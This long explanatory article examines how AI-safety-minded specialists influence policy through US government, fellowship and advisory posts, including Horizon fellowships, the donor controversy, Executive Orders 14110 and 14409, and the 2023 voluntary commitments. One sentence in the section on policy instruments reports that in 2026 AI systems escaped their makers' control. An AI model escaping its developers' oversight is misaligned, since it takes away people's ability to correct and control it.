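# Government Posts and Advisory Roles as Channels for AI Safety Influence

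## What posts are there, and how can someone in one change AI policy?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people with this concern do technical research or campaign. Others have gone to work for governments in the White House, ministries, legislators' offices, advisory bodies, and AI safety institutes, which test frontier models and study their risks.

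Government posts are attractive because a government can make a company do something it would rather not do, but hardly anyone in these posts has that power personally. They write drafts, give advice and sit in meetings. Whether that changes policy depends on the post, the kind of document they are drafting and, to a large degree, timing.

### The posts

In most governments the main division is between political appointees, whom the government of the day chooses and who normally leave with it, and career civil servants, whom agencies hire on merit and who serve successive governments. The United States has unusually many political appointees. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) puts them at about 3,700, among more than 7,000 people who lead the federal bureaucracy. Roughly 1,200 posts, such as agency head, top deputy and general counsel, need the Senate's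 consent, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve*. The president fills others, including most senior White House jobs, without a Senate vote. Agencies appoint the rest, some as senior executives and some, at lower levels, as policy or confidential assistants. Britain, by contrast, has somewhat over a hundred special advisers, who are ministers' personal political staff.

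Around this core sit several looser arrangements, and many AI specialists enter government through them.

| Post | Who appoints | How long it lasts | What the holder can sign or draft | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | The president or a minister, or an agency head | Usually until that government leaves | The most senior sign rules, guidance and agreements; the rest draft them | The president, minister or agency head, usually at will |
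| Career official | An agency, after open competition | Indefinitely, across governments | Drafts rules, guidance and budgets; signs what superiors delegate | The agency, normally for cause and by a set procedure |
| Secondee (an expert on loan from a university, institute or company) | The host agency and the home institution, by agreement | A fixed time; in the US usually up to two years, with an extension possible | Drafts alongside career colleagues | Either institution, by ending the loan |
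| Fellow | A fellowship programme, with a host office's consent | Usually one or two years | Drafts memos, hearing questions and bill text; signs nothing | The programme or the host office |
| Legislative aide | A legislator or committee chair | As long as the legislator wants the aide and keeps the seat | Drafts bills, amendments and letters for the legislator to sign | The legislator |
| Safety-institute researcher | The institute | A permanent or fixed-term contract | Designs tests and drafts reports on models | The institute or its parent department, under employment rules |
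| Advisory-committee member | A president, minister or agency head | A fixed term, or until the committee lapses | Signs the committee's advice, which binds nobody | Usually whoever made the appointment |
| Independent chair | The public body that commissions the work | Until the document is finished | Leads the drafting; the commissioning body decides whether to adopt the text | The commissioning body |

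The posts with the most authority are mostly the least secure. A US president can dismiss most political appointees at any time without giving a reason. Some appointees do stay on under a new president. Robert Gates, George W. Bush's Secretary of Defense, remained until 2011 at Barack Obama's request. Congress has given some officials, chiefly on regulatory boards, fixed terms or limited the grounds for removing them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court struck down such limits for the single heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021. Career officials can usually keep their jobs when the government changes, but they must then work for whatever policy the new one prefers.

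Technical posts are also subject to politics. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts that CAISI, the US testing body within the standards agency NIST, hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. A job can also change while someone holds it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the body, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would answer to two presidential advisers.

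### The instruments

People in these posts work on documents, and the documents differ greatly in how easily a later government can undo them.

A voluntary agreement is a promise by companies that is not legally binding. It can be ready in days, and it lasts only as long as both sides choose to keep it. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. According to ABC News, his administration had still not explained in November how it would check what the companies did.

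Guidance is an agency's written advice on how to do something well or how to comply with an existing rule. The agency can withdraw it about as easily as it issued it. Yet guidance sometimes becomes difficult for agencies to ignore, as the Federation of American Scientists shows with NIST's cybersecurity framework. A 2014 act of Congress kept the framework's standards voluntary, but federal agencies already faced yearly security audits by their inspectors general. In 2016 officials matched the audit measures to the framework's five functions, so an agency that ignored the framework now risked a poor result in a compulsory audit. This change needed someone who knew how the audits worked, but no new law, executive order or extra money.

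An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It does not by itself bind companies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI.

A regulation, in the American sense, is a rule that an agency makes under powers Congress has given it, and companies must obey it. The agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take comments from the public and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Repeal generally requires the same procedure, so the slowness that exasperates a rule's authors later protects their work. (The EU uses the word differently. Its AI Act is a "regulation", but it is a full statute, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments enacted together.)

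Congress normally sets up a programme by passing an authorization, which permits it, and an appropriation, which funds it. An appropriation is itself a law, so it ranks high among policy instruments, but most of its money is for a single year. A programme can therefore end simply because Congress doesn't renew its funds. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' figures.

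A statute is the hardest of these to undo, because repealing it requires both chambers of Congress and either the president's signature or a veto override. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House and the Senate have yet to vote on it.

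### Waiting for a window

An official with a good draft has no influence until someone takes an interest in it. The best-known account of how that happens is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of why people in and around government pay attention to some subjects and not others at a given time.

Kingdon argued that three kinds of activity go on more or less independently, like separate streams. Accidents, crises or new figures draw attention to problems. Specialists develop solutions, often with no prospect of adoption. Political conditions change for separate reasons, such as an election or a shift in the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that something as small as a newly appointed judge can be enough to change them. Policy changes when the streams meet in a brief "window", in which people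 are paying attention, a workable solution exists, and those in charge have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts to another problem.

The solution therefore has to exist before anyone asks for it. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's line that policy entrepreneurs, the people who join the streams, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". This is much of the case for holding a junior post through dull years. When a minister suddenly wants an answer by the evening, they have to rely on texts that already exist and people who happen to be in the building. Someone inside can also do a little to bring that moment about, by choosing what goes into the minister's folder or suggesting the subject of a hearing. Whoever writes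 the first draft also has an advantage, because everyone who comes later is arguing about amendments to it.

Critics usually complain that Kingdon's streams are a figure of speech. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that scholars have confused a metaphor with a model, which holds back testable theories. Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that the concepts are popular because they are flexible enough to fit most cases, and that this flexibility is also their weakness. The complaint seems right. After any success, one can always find a problem, a solution and a political mood that came together, but the theory gives little help in predicting the next success. It is more useful as practical advice to have the text ready than as an explanation of why one text won and another lost.

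### Supplying the facts

Kingdon's entrepreneur could be promoting almost any solution. Experts have a further source of influence because officials may not understand the problem without them. Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, gave the standard account of this influence. Haas defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The community's members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project.

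Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are, let alone how to pursue them. They often admit this only after a crisis, though a scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect. They then turn to specialists, who shape what the leaders want by explaining the problem and the likely results of each choice. This influence lasts if members of the specialists' community take up posts in the administration, because their view of the problem becomes the office's view. A researcher who recruits five like-minded colleagues into a testing institute therefore probably has more long-term influence than one who wins an argument in a meeting.

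Haas acknowledged that policy decisions determine who gains and who loses, however much technical advice informs them. He conceded that earlier studies had found scientists had only slight and passing influence on American policy. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, he wrote, issues tend to be decided more on political merits than technical ones. This limit matters especially for AI, because well-qualified researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. People worried about catastrophic risk look like an epistemic community when considered alone, but a president can easily find other experts who tell him something different.

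Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises the research that followed Haas for looking mostly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases are a poor basis for judging influence, especially if scholars pick the ones where experts seem to have won. The focus on scientists also leaves out much of what matters in AI policy, where companies hold many of the relevant facts. This makes an official's power to convene those companies useful. A government can bring rival developers together, and the official who draws up the guest list and the agenda has some say over what they discuss.

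### One sentence, from memo to duty

Suppose a secondee at the US testing body writes in a memo that developers must give the body access to every frontier model for 90 days before release. This example is hypothetical, but a similar proposal went through the White House in the spring of 2026, and its history shows several points at which such a requirement can be dropped.

The memo may go no further than the secondee's manager. If it does, a lawyer will ask which statute allows the government to write "must". If none does, the word has to be replaced with a weaker verb. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to offer access. A separate clause rules out using that part of the order to create any mandatory licence or permit for new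 models.

Other departments then comment on the draft, and they have their own views on who should be in charge. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, which it gained after the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. By this point the secondee's sentence no longer mentions their own institute, and it covers only models with dangerous cyber capabilities instead of "every frontier model."

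The length of the government's access to a model is also negotiable. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some people in industry wanted 14, and the signed order has 30. Those 30 days come before the model's release to other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release.

An executive order then needs the president's signature. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Between the night before and that morning, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks, whom Trump had earlier appointed as his AI adviser, all spoke with the president, according to Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump called off the signing and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He signed a revised version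 on 2 June.

Signing the order did not guarantee that agencies would carry it out, because it depends on Congress providing money and gives nobody a right to sue if agencies do nothing. Officials completed the voluntary framework in August, but the White House did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not see what had happened to the access clause.

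The secondee's sentence would become a binding duty only if Congress passed a statute imposing it or empowering an agency to impose it. In the second case, the agency would have to write a regulation, which companies could challenge in court. Somebody would also have to pay for testers able to use the 90 days, and set a penalty for a developer that refused. Most of the people making these decisions would never have heard of the secondee, and the sentence could fail at any stage.

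### Who gets the credit

All this makes it hard to establish what any one official achieved. For example, a safety-minded official could say that the government got 30 days rather than 14 because someone fought for more time, while a lobbyist could say that it got 30 rather than 90 because of lobbying. Both may be right, or the president's staff may have settled on 30 for unrelated reasons. Even in the case of the cancelled signing, the timing of the phone calls beforehand suggests but does not prove that the callers changed Trump's mind.

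People who know how an official influenced a policy usually keep quiet about it. Confidentiality rules bind many of them, custom gives the credit to the minister or president, and an official who boasts of steering a policy will find colleagues less willing to share the next draft. ABC News' account of CAISSI's new reporting line relies on two former officials who would not give their names. Those who do talk tend to have a motive, such as selling a memoir or impressing a funder. Some of the most useful work, such as persuading a department to drop a bad clause before publication, leaves no trace in print.

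As a partial remedy, Haas and his contributors followed policymakers' beliefs and behaviour within one country over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. The comparison between countries is rough for AI, because only a handful of governments have done much and they watch one another closely. The next best evidence is a dated draft, or a budget line that appeared soon after a particular person arrived.

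## How do AI experts get into government, and who pays for them?

Most American civil servants get their jobs through open competition. An agency advertises the post, human-resources staff screen and rank the applicants, with preference for military veterans, and a manager picks from a short list. The process is slow, and if the work involves secrets, getting a security clearance can add months. Salaries on the main federal pay scale stop just short of $200,000, while leading AI companies commonly pay experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars plus shares.

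When candidates are scarce or the need is critical, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, can let an agency hire directly, without the ranking or the veterans' preference. Agencies can also take on outside experts for a fixed term or a limited number of days a year. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for limited tours. OPM does the recruiting, but each agency has to hire, onboard and fund its own recruits. In *US Tech Force*, the legal research institute LawAI says this is likely to cause friction. It suggests that Congress set aside money for these costs and that agencies use interim clearances to avoid delays.

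### Loans from universities and non-profits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 gives federal agencies another way around the pay scale. A university or non-profit can lend an agency an employee, who usually stays on the lender's payroll.

The procedure described in OPM's guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, is simple. The two institutions sign a written agreement covering duties, length and costs, which OPM does not have to approve. A non-profit first needs an agency to certify that it is eligible, and one certification can be used across the whole government. The secondee must have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days. The usual two-year loan can be extended by up to two more years, but it ends immediately if the secondee leaves the home employer. Secondees may lead projects and assign work, but they may not rate or discipline federal employees.

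The host agency can pay all, some or none of a secondee's cost. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. Because the split varies, it is easy to misread who is funding a secondee. A university may pay the salary every month and recover the full amount from the government, or a non-profit may cover everything from a donor's grant.

Nobody knows how many AI specialists have come in on such loans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four agencies that it expected to use them often. In *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), GAO found that people on loan made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at each. It could not give a government-wide figure because OPM's data were incomplete. GAO recommended that OPM fix the data, but OPM disagreed.

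### Fellowships

Fellowship programmes find specialists, pay them and help place them in government offices. The oldest well-known programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and later expanded to federal agencies. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

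The programme with the closest links to AI safety is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began in 2022. According to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, by early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training another 35, its largest cohort so far. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the steps for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time and remotely in how government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. The offices decide whom to take, and nearly everyone finds a place. Horizon then pays the salary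 while the host office directs the work, usually for a year, with the possibility of a second.

Pay varies a good deal between programmes. The TechCongress figures below come from its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Horizon's rapid-response fellowship is for people experienced enough to start work on AI security in federal offices immediately. Its figures come from Ogar (2026), *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

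| Fellowship | Pay, at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| TechCongress, early career (2026) | $73,500 |
| TechCongress, mid-career | $96,720 |
| Horizon junior fellow, think tanks only (2027) | $78,000 |
| Horizon fellow (2027) | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow (2027) | $190,000 or more |
| Horizon rapid-response fellow (2026) | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
| Horizon rapid-response senior fellow (2026) | from $250,000 |

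All of these amounts are still well below what an experienced researcher could earn at a leading AI company. But a rapid-response senior fellow earns more than the career officials they work alongside, whose salaries are capped by the federal pay scale.

Many fellows stay in policy. Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, and TechCongress says 30 of its first 123 fellows became full-time congressional staff. The two figures aren't comparable, because Horizon counts policy jobs of any kind while TechCongress counts only people who stayed in Congress. Neither figure shows that the fellowship led to these careers, since most people who apply to spend a year in a Senate office already wanted to work in policy.

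These routes stayed open after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. TechCongress's 2026 fellows include one with Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, and another with the House Judiciary Committee's Democratic minority staff (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed OPM to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for national security work, and an executive order directed it to expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes both and announces the rapid-response fellowship. It also reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and that AI specialists had recently left the White House's cyber office. Some of the new recruits will therefore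 be filling gaps that the administration created.

### The dispute over donors

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* turned the question of who pays into a public dispute. The story was about Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022, the foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort.

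Politico found that this money was supporting more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies developing advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

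Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Politico also found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that welcomed applicants who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes and in how technology affects the distant future, though it said candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview.

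Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that in July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department to ask who was working there on IPA loans. In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz wrote that agencies had finished all the 180-day tasks in President Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and suggested that borrowed staff may have done the work. He said that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce, and concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside".

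Cruz had little evidence for such a strong conclusion. He himself listed other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or giving existing staff extra duties. He relied on a newspaper report for his evidence about Moskovitz and on the Politico story for his evidence that fellows served their funders. He also generalized from two rich individuals, Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to "large AI technology companies" without showing that any company had paid anyone. His demand for records was more reasonable, given that OPM could not supply them. Later that year he asked the Justice Department for documents on whether a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had registered as a foreign agent (FedScoop).

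The most detailed allegation appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). It concerned two people from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

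The newspaper reported that some saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had backed Anthropic's first big fundraising round around the time the two men entered the White House. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts.

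### Instructions, or people who already agreed?

A donor might tell an official what to do, or might support people who already share the donor's views and so help them get into office. These two kinds of influence require different evidence and different remedies, though critics often conflate them.

Politico, Cruz and the Washington Examiner have published no evidence that a donor gave instructions, such as a message to the official, a report back to the funder, or an official's change of position to suit the donor. In Buchanan's case, the payment records weaken the allegation, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. Open Philanthropy's grants had helped build the think tank where he made his career, but on this evidence they did not pay for his White House work. The newspaper's evidence of Anthropic's approval is a letter from 2025, about four years after Buchanan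 was hired. The letter shows that the company liked the policy, as did many national security officials who had no connection with Moskovitz.

Licensing is an awkward example for the critics too. If fellows had been advancing the interests of the donor's companies, those companies would probably have wanted what the fellows' offices were proposing. OpenAI's chief executive did call for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was the company Moskovitz held shares in, and he had promised to put any profits back into philanthropy.

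The evidence that like-minded people found one another is much better. The 2022 document openly invited applicants who shared the foundation's interests, though it did not require shared interests. Matheny recruited a colleague from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an earlier Washington Examiner story, reported that a Horizon co-founder and its senior programme director had also worked at CSET, and that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's charities, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

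The influence these ties give donors has limits. Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and others at think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Legislators choose their fellows and can ignore them. Matheny was a government official when he chose Buchanan, and people in charge of new offices very often hire former colleagues. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that the ties did not mean donors were dictating anyone's opinions, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

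So the evidence supports selection, though only an indirect kind in Buchanan's case. That is a less serious charge than Cruz's, but it isn't trivial. A senator's office with no AI specialist will tend to take one from whatever pool is available, and whoever funds that pool has some say over which worries the office hears about first. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Congress may give AI its attention only once. If so, the time fellows spend on extinction leaves less for bias or privacy.

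Ethics law was not written to deal with the financial interests of donors who fund a secondee's home institution. According to OPM's summary, secondees may not take part in matters in which they, their immediate family, a partner or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. That covers Georgetown's investments, but not obviously those of a Georgetown donor. Disclosure would help, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, called for it in 2023. Another remedy is to spread the funding. TechCongress lets no funder supply more than 20 per cent of its budget and gives funders no influence over who gets a fellowship or where fellows go. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

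### Is such a post worth taking?

People who want to reduce risks from AI may consider these posts as a career step or as something to fund. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, puts the fellowship under "global catastrophic risks" and recommends it for building skills and testing one's fit for a policy career. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, tells donors that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service, and argues that more money would produce more such people.

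A 2027 Horizon fellow costs $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, not counting relocation, training or Horizon's own staff. If nine in ten fellows stay in policy, a donor spends about $167,000 for each one who does. TechCongress pays less per fellow, but roughly one in four become congressional staff, so at its mid-career stipend it spends nearly $400,000 for each one who does.

What the donor or the fellow gets for this is much harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, has long recommended government work on AI, largely because a small chance of improving a very big decision can be worth more than a certain but minor benefit. In a hypothetical example, an aide has a one-in-ten chance of making a $100 million programme 2 per cent more effective. The expected gain is $200,000, which is more than a Horizon fellow costs. But if this aide had not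 taken the job, someone else probably would have, perhaps with an 8 per cent chance of achieving the same thing. The expected gain from having this aide instead is then only $40,000.

Both probabilities are guesses, and changing either one can reverse the conclusion. It is hard to tell even in hindsight whether an official changed a policy, so a forecast made before the official starts can't be accurate to the nearest hundred thousand dollars. The calculation also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If Raji is right about licensing, an aide who got it adopted would have made things worse. And if a controversial donor funded the start of an official's career, opponents have a reason to distrust both the official and the policy.

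The argument is strongest where the post would otherwise go unfilled. A congressional office with no technical staff has no other AI specialist to rely on and may turn to a company's lobbyists instead. Zwetsloot made this point to Politico, adding that he hoped government would one day have enough experts of its own to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

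## What did White House staff achieve on AI in 2023 and 2024?

At the start of 2023, the US government had hardly any policy on the safety of frontier models. Over the next two years, President Biden's staff obtained safety promises from 16 companies, wrote an executive order with 150 tasks for federal agencies, helped set up a testing institute and drafted a national security memorandum on AI.

A small group did much of the White House's work on AI. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and his deputy Bruce Reed had the authority to make departments act quickly. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown academic who had come on loan in 2021, became special adviser on AI in June 2023.

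Buchanan and several colleagues had wanted action on AI well before the public took an interest. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled working in 2021 and 2022 to limit sales of advanced chips to China, while the rest of the world was preoccupied with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The government issued those limits in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and those who had been saying AI mattered suddenly had the president's attention. This mostly fits Kingdon's account of specialists waiting for a window, but they secured the chip limits before it opened. Buchanan credits that largely to a sympathetic boss, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan.

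### The voluntary commitments

*The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes Prabhakar taking a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Biden what AI could do. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) dates a ChatGPT demonstration to April, when Biden also saw fake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog.

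In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought the leading companies' chief executives to the White House to discuss voluntary commitments. Staff then worked on the text with the companies, which returned in July to announce it, as Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for people in AI policy. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

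1. test models for dangers before release, using outsiders as well as their own staff;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and proper uses;
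7. do research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Neither side has published a record of the negotiations, but the wording of the commitments suggests what the companies obtained. In July 2023 the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company did not have to test anything it was already selling. A company well behind the leaders might never have built a model they covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The companies accepted the commitments only until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and the White House set no penalty for breaking them.

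The promises also gave American diplomats something to offer abroad. The G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Buchanan said at a think-tank event that the code drew heavily on the companies' promises (transcript, CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

### Did the companies keep their word?

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched all 16 companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled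 the disagreements by discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic gave evidence of an insider-threat programme. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding people who report flaws, and half scored zero. This is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were sharing non-public information with the government. Watermarking had the highest average, 92 per cent, but half the companies made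 no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how, so a score of 17 per cent may understate how much of the promised security exists. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also doesn't show that the commitment changed what a company did. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

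Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. Some were too vague to check, some made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models, and the White House created no way to monitor any of them. Buchanan said in 2024 that the public could monitor them, because companies were publishing long test reports with every major release. His argument is fair for testing, but outsiders can't see how well a company protects its model weights.

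### Why an executive order, and who wrote it

Only Congress could have turned all these promises into lasting law, and in 2023 it was just starting to debate AI. It was also busy choosing a new House speaker, dealing with Ukraine funding and keeping the government open. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and told Zients, "We can't move at a normal government pace," according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). An executive order needed only his signature. Raul and Mushka, lawyers writing in Lawfare, expected its requirements to be in force before the EU had adopted and implemented its AI Act.

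Biden's staff did not present the order as a substitute for legislation. The day after signing it, Biden met the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, and Buchanan called the meeting bipartisan and collaborative. But by June 2024, Buchanan was saying that few bills had moved and that it was an election year. An order was easier to undo than a law, but the realistic alternative for staff who wanted binding rules in 2023 was to wait for legislation.

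It is less clear who drafted the order. Biden's cabinet and his council of science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) named Prabhakar as one of the people Biden consulted. Landers and Barr report that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led on national security recommendations. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide, also worked on the order. Four days before the signing, Biden went through the text with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

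Landers and Barr also relay a claim from Barack Obama's aides that the former president helped draft the order, but the aides described a series of conversations with company leaders, academics and members of Congress rather than work on the text. Without dated drafts, outsiders can't match particular provisions to particular people. The chief of staff's office probably had the most effect on how quickly the work moved. Buchanan said that the government moved much faster when Zients cared about something.

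The companies seem to have had less say in the order than in the commitments. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Buchanan said they had not known that the order would require them to share test results, and that some were unhappy about it. By his account, they rarely lobbied him for particular policies and mostly told him that powerful AI was coming sooner than he thought and that they would need a lot of electricity. Buchanan was defending his own record, and by late 2025 he was also doing some advisory work for Anthropic and other companies. But his claim that the companies did not expect the requirement is specific, and they could easily contradict it if it were false.

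### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. Most of it instructs agencies, but one part placed a duty on companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they were protecting those weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (calculations such as additions and multiplications). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very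 large computing clusters also had to report them.

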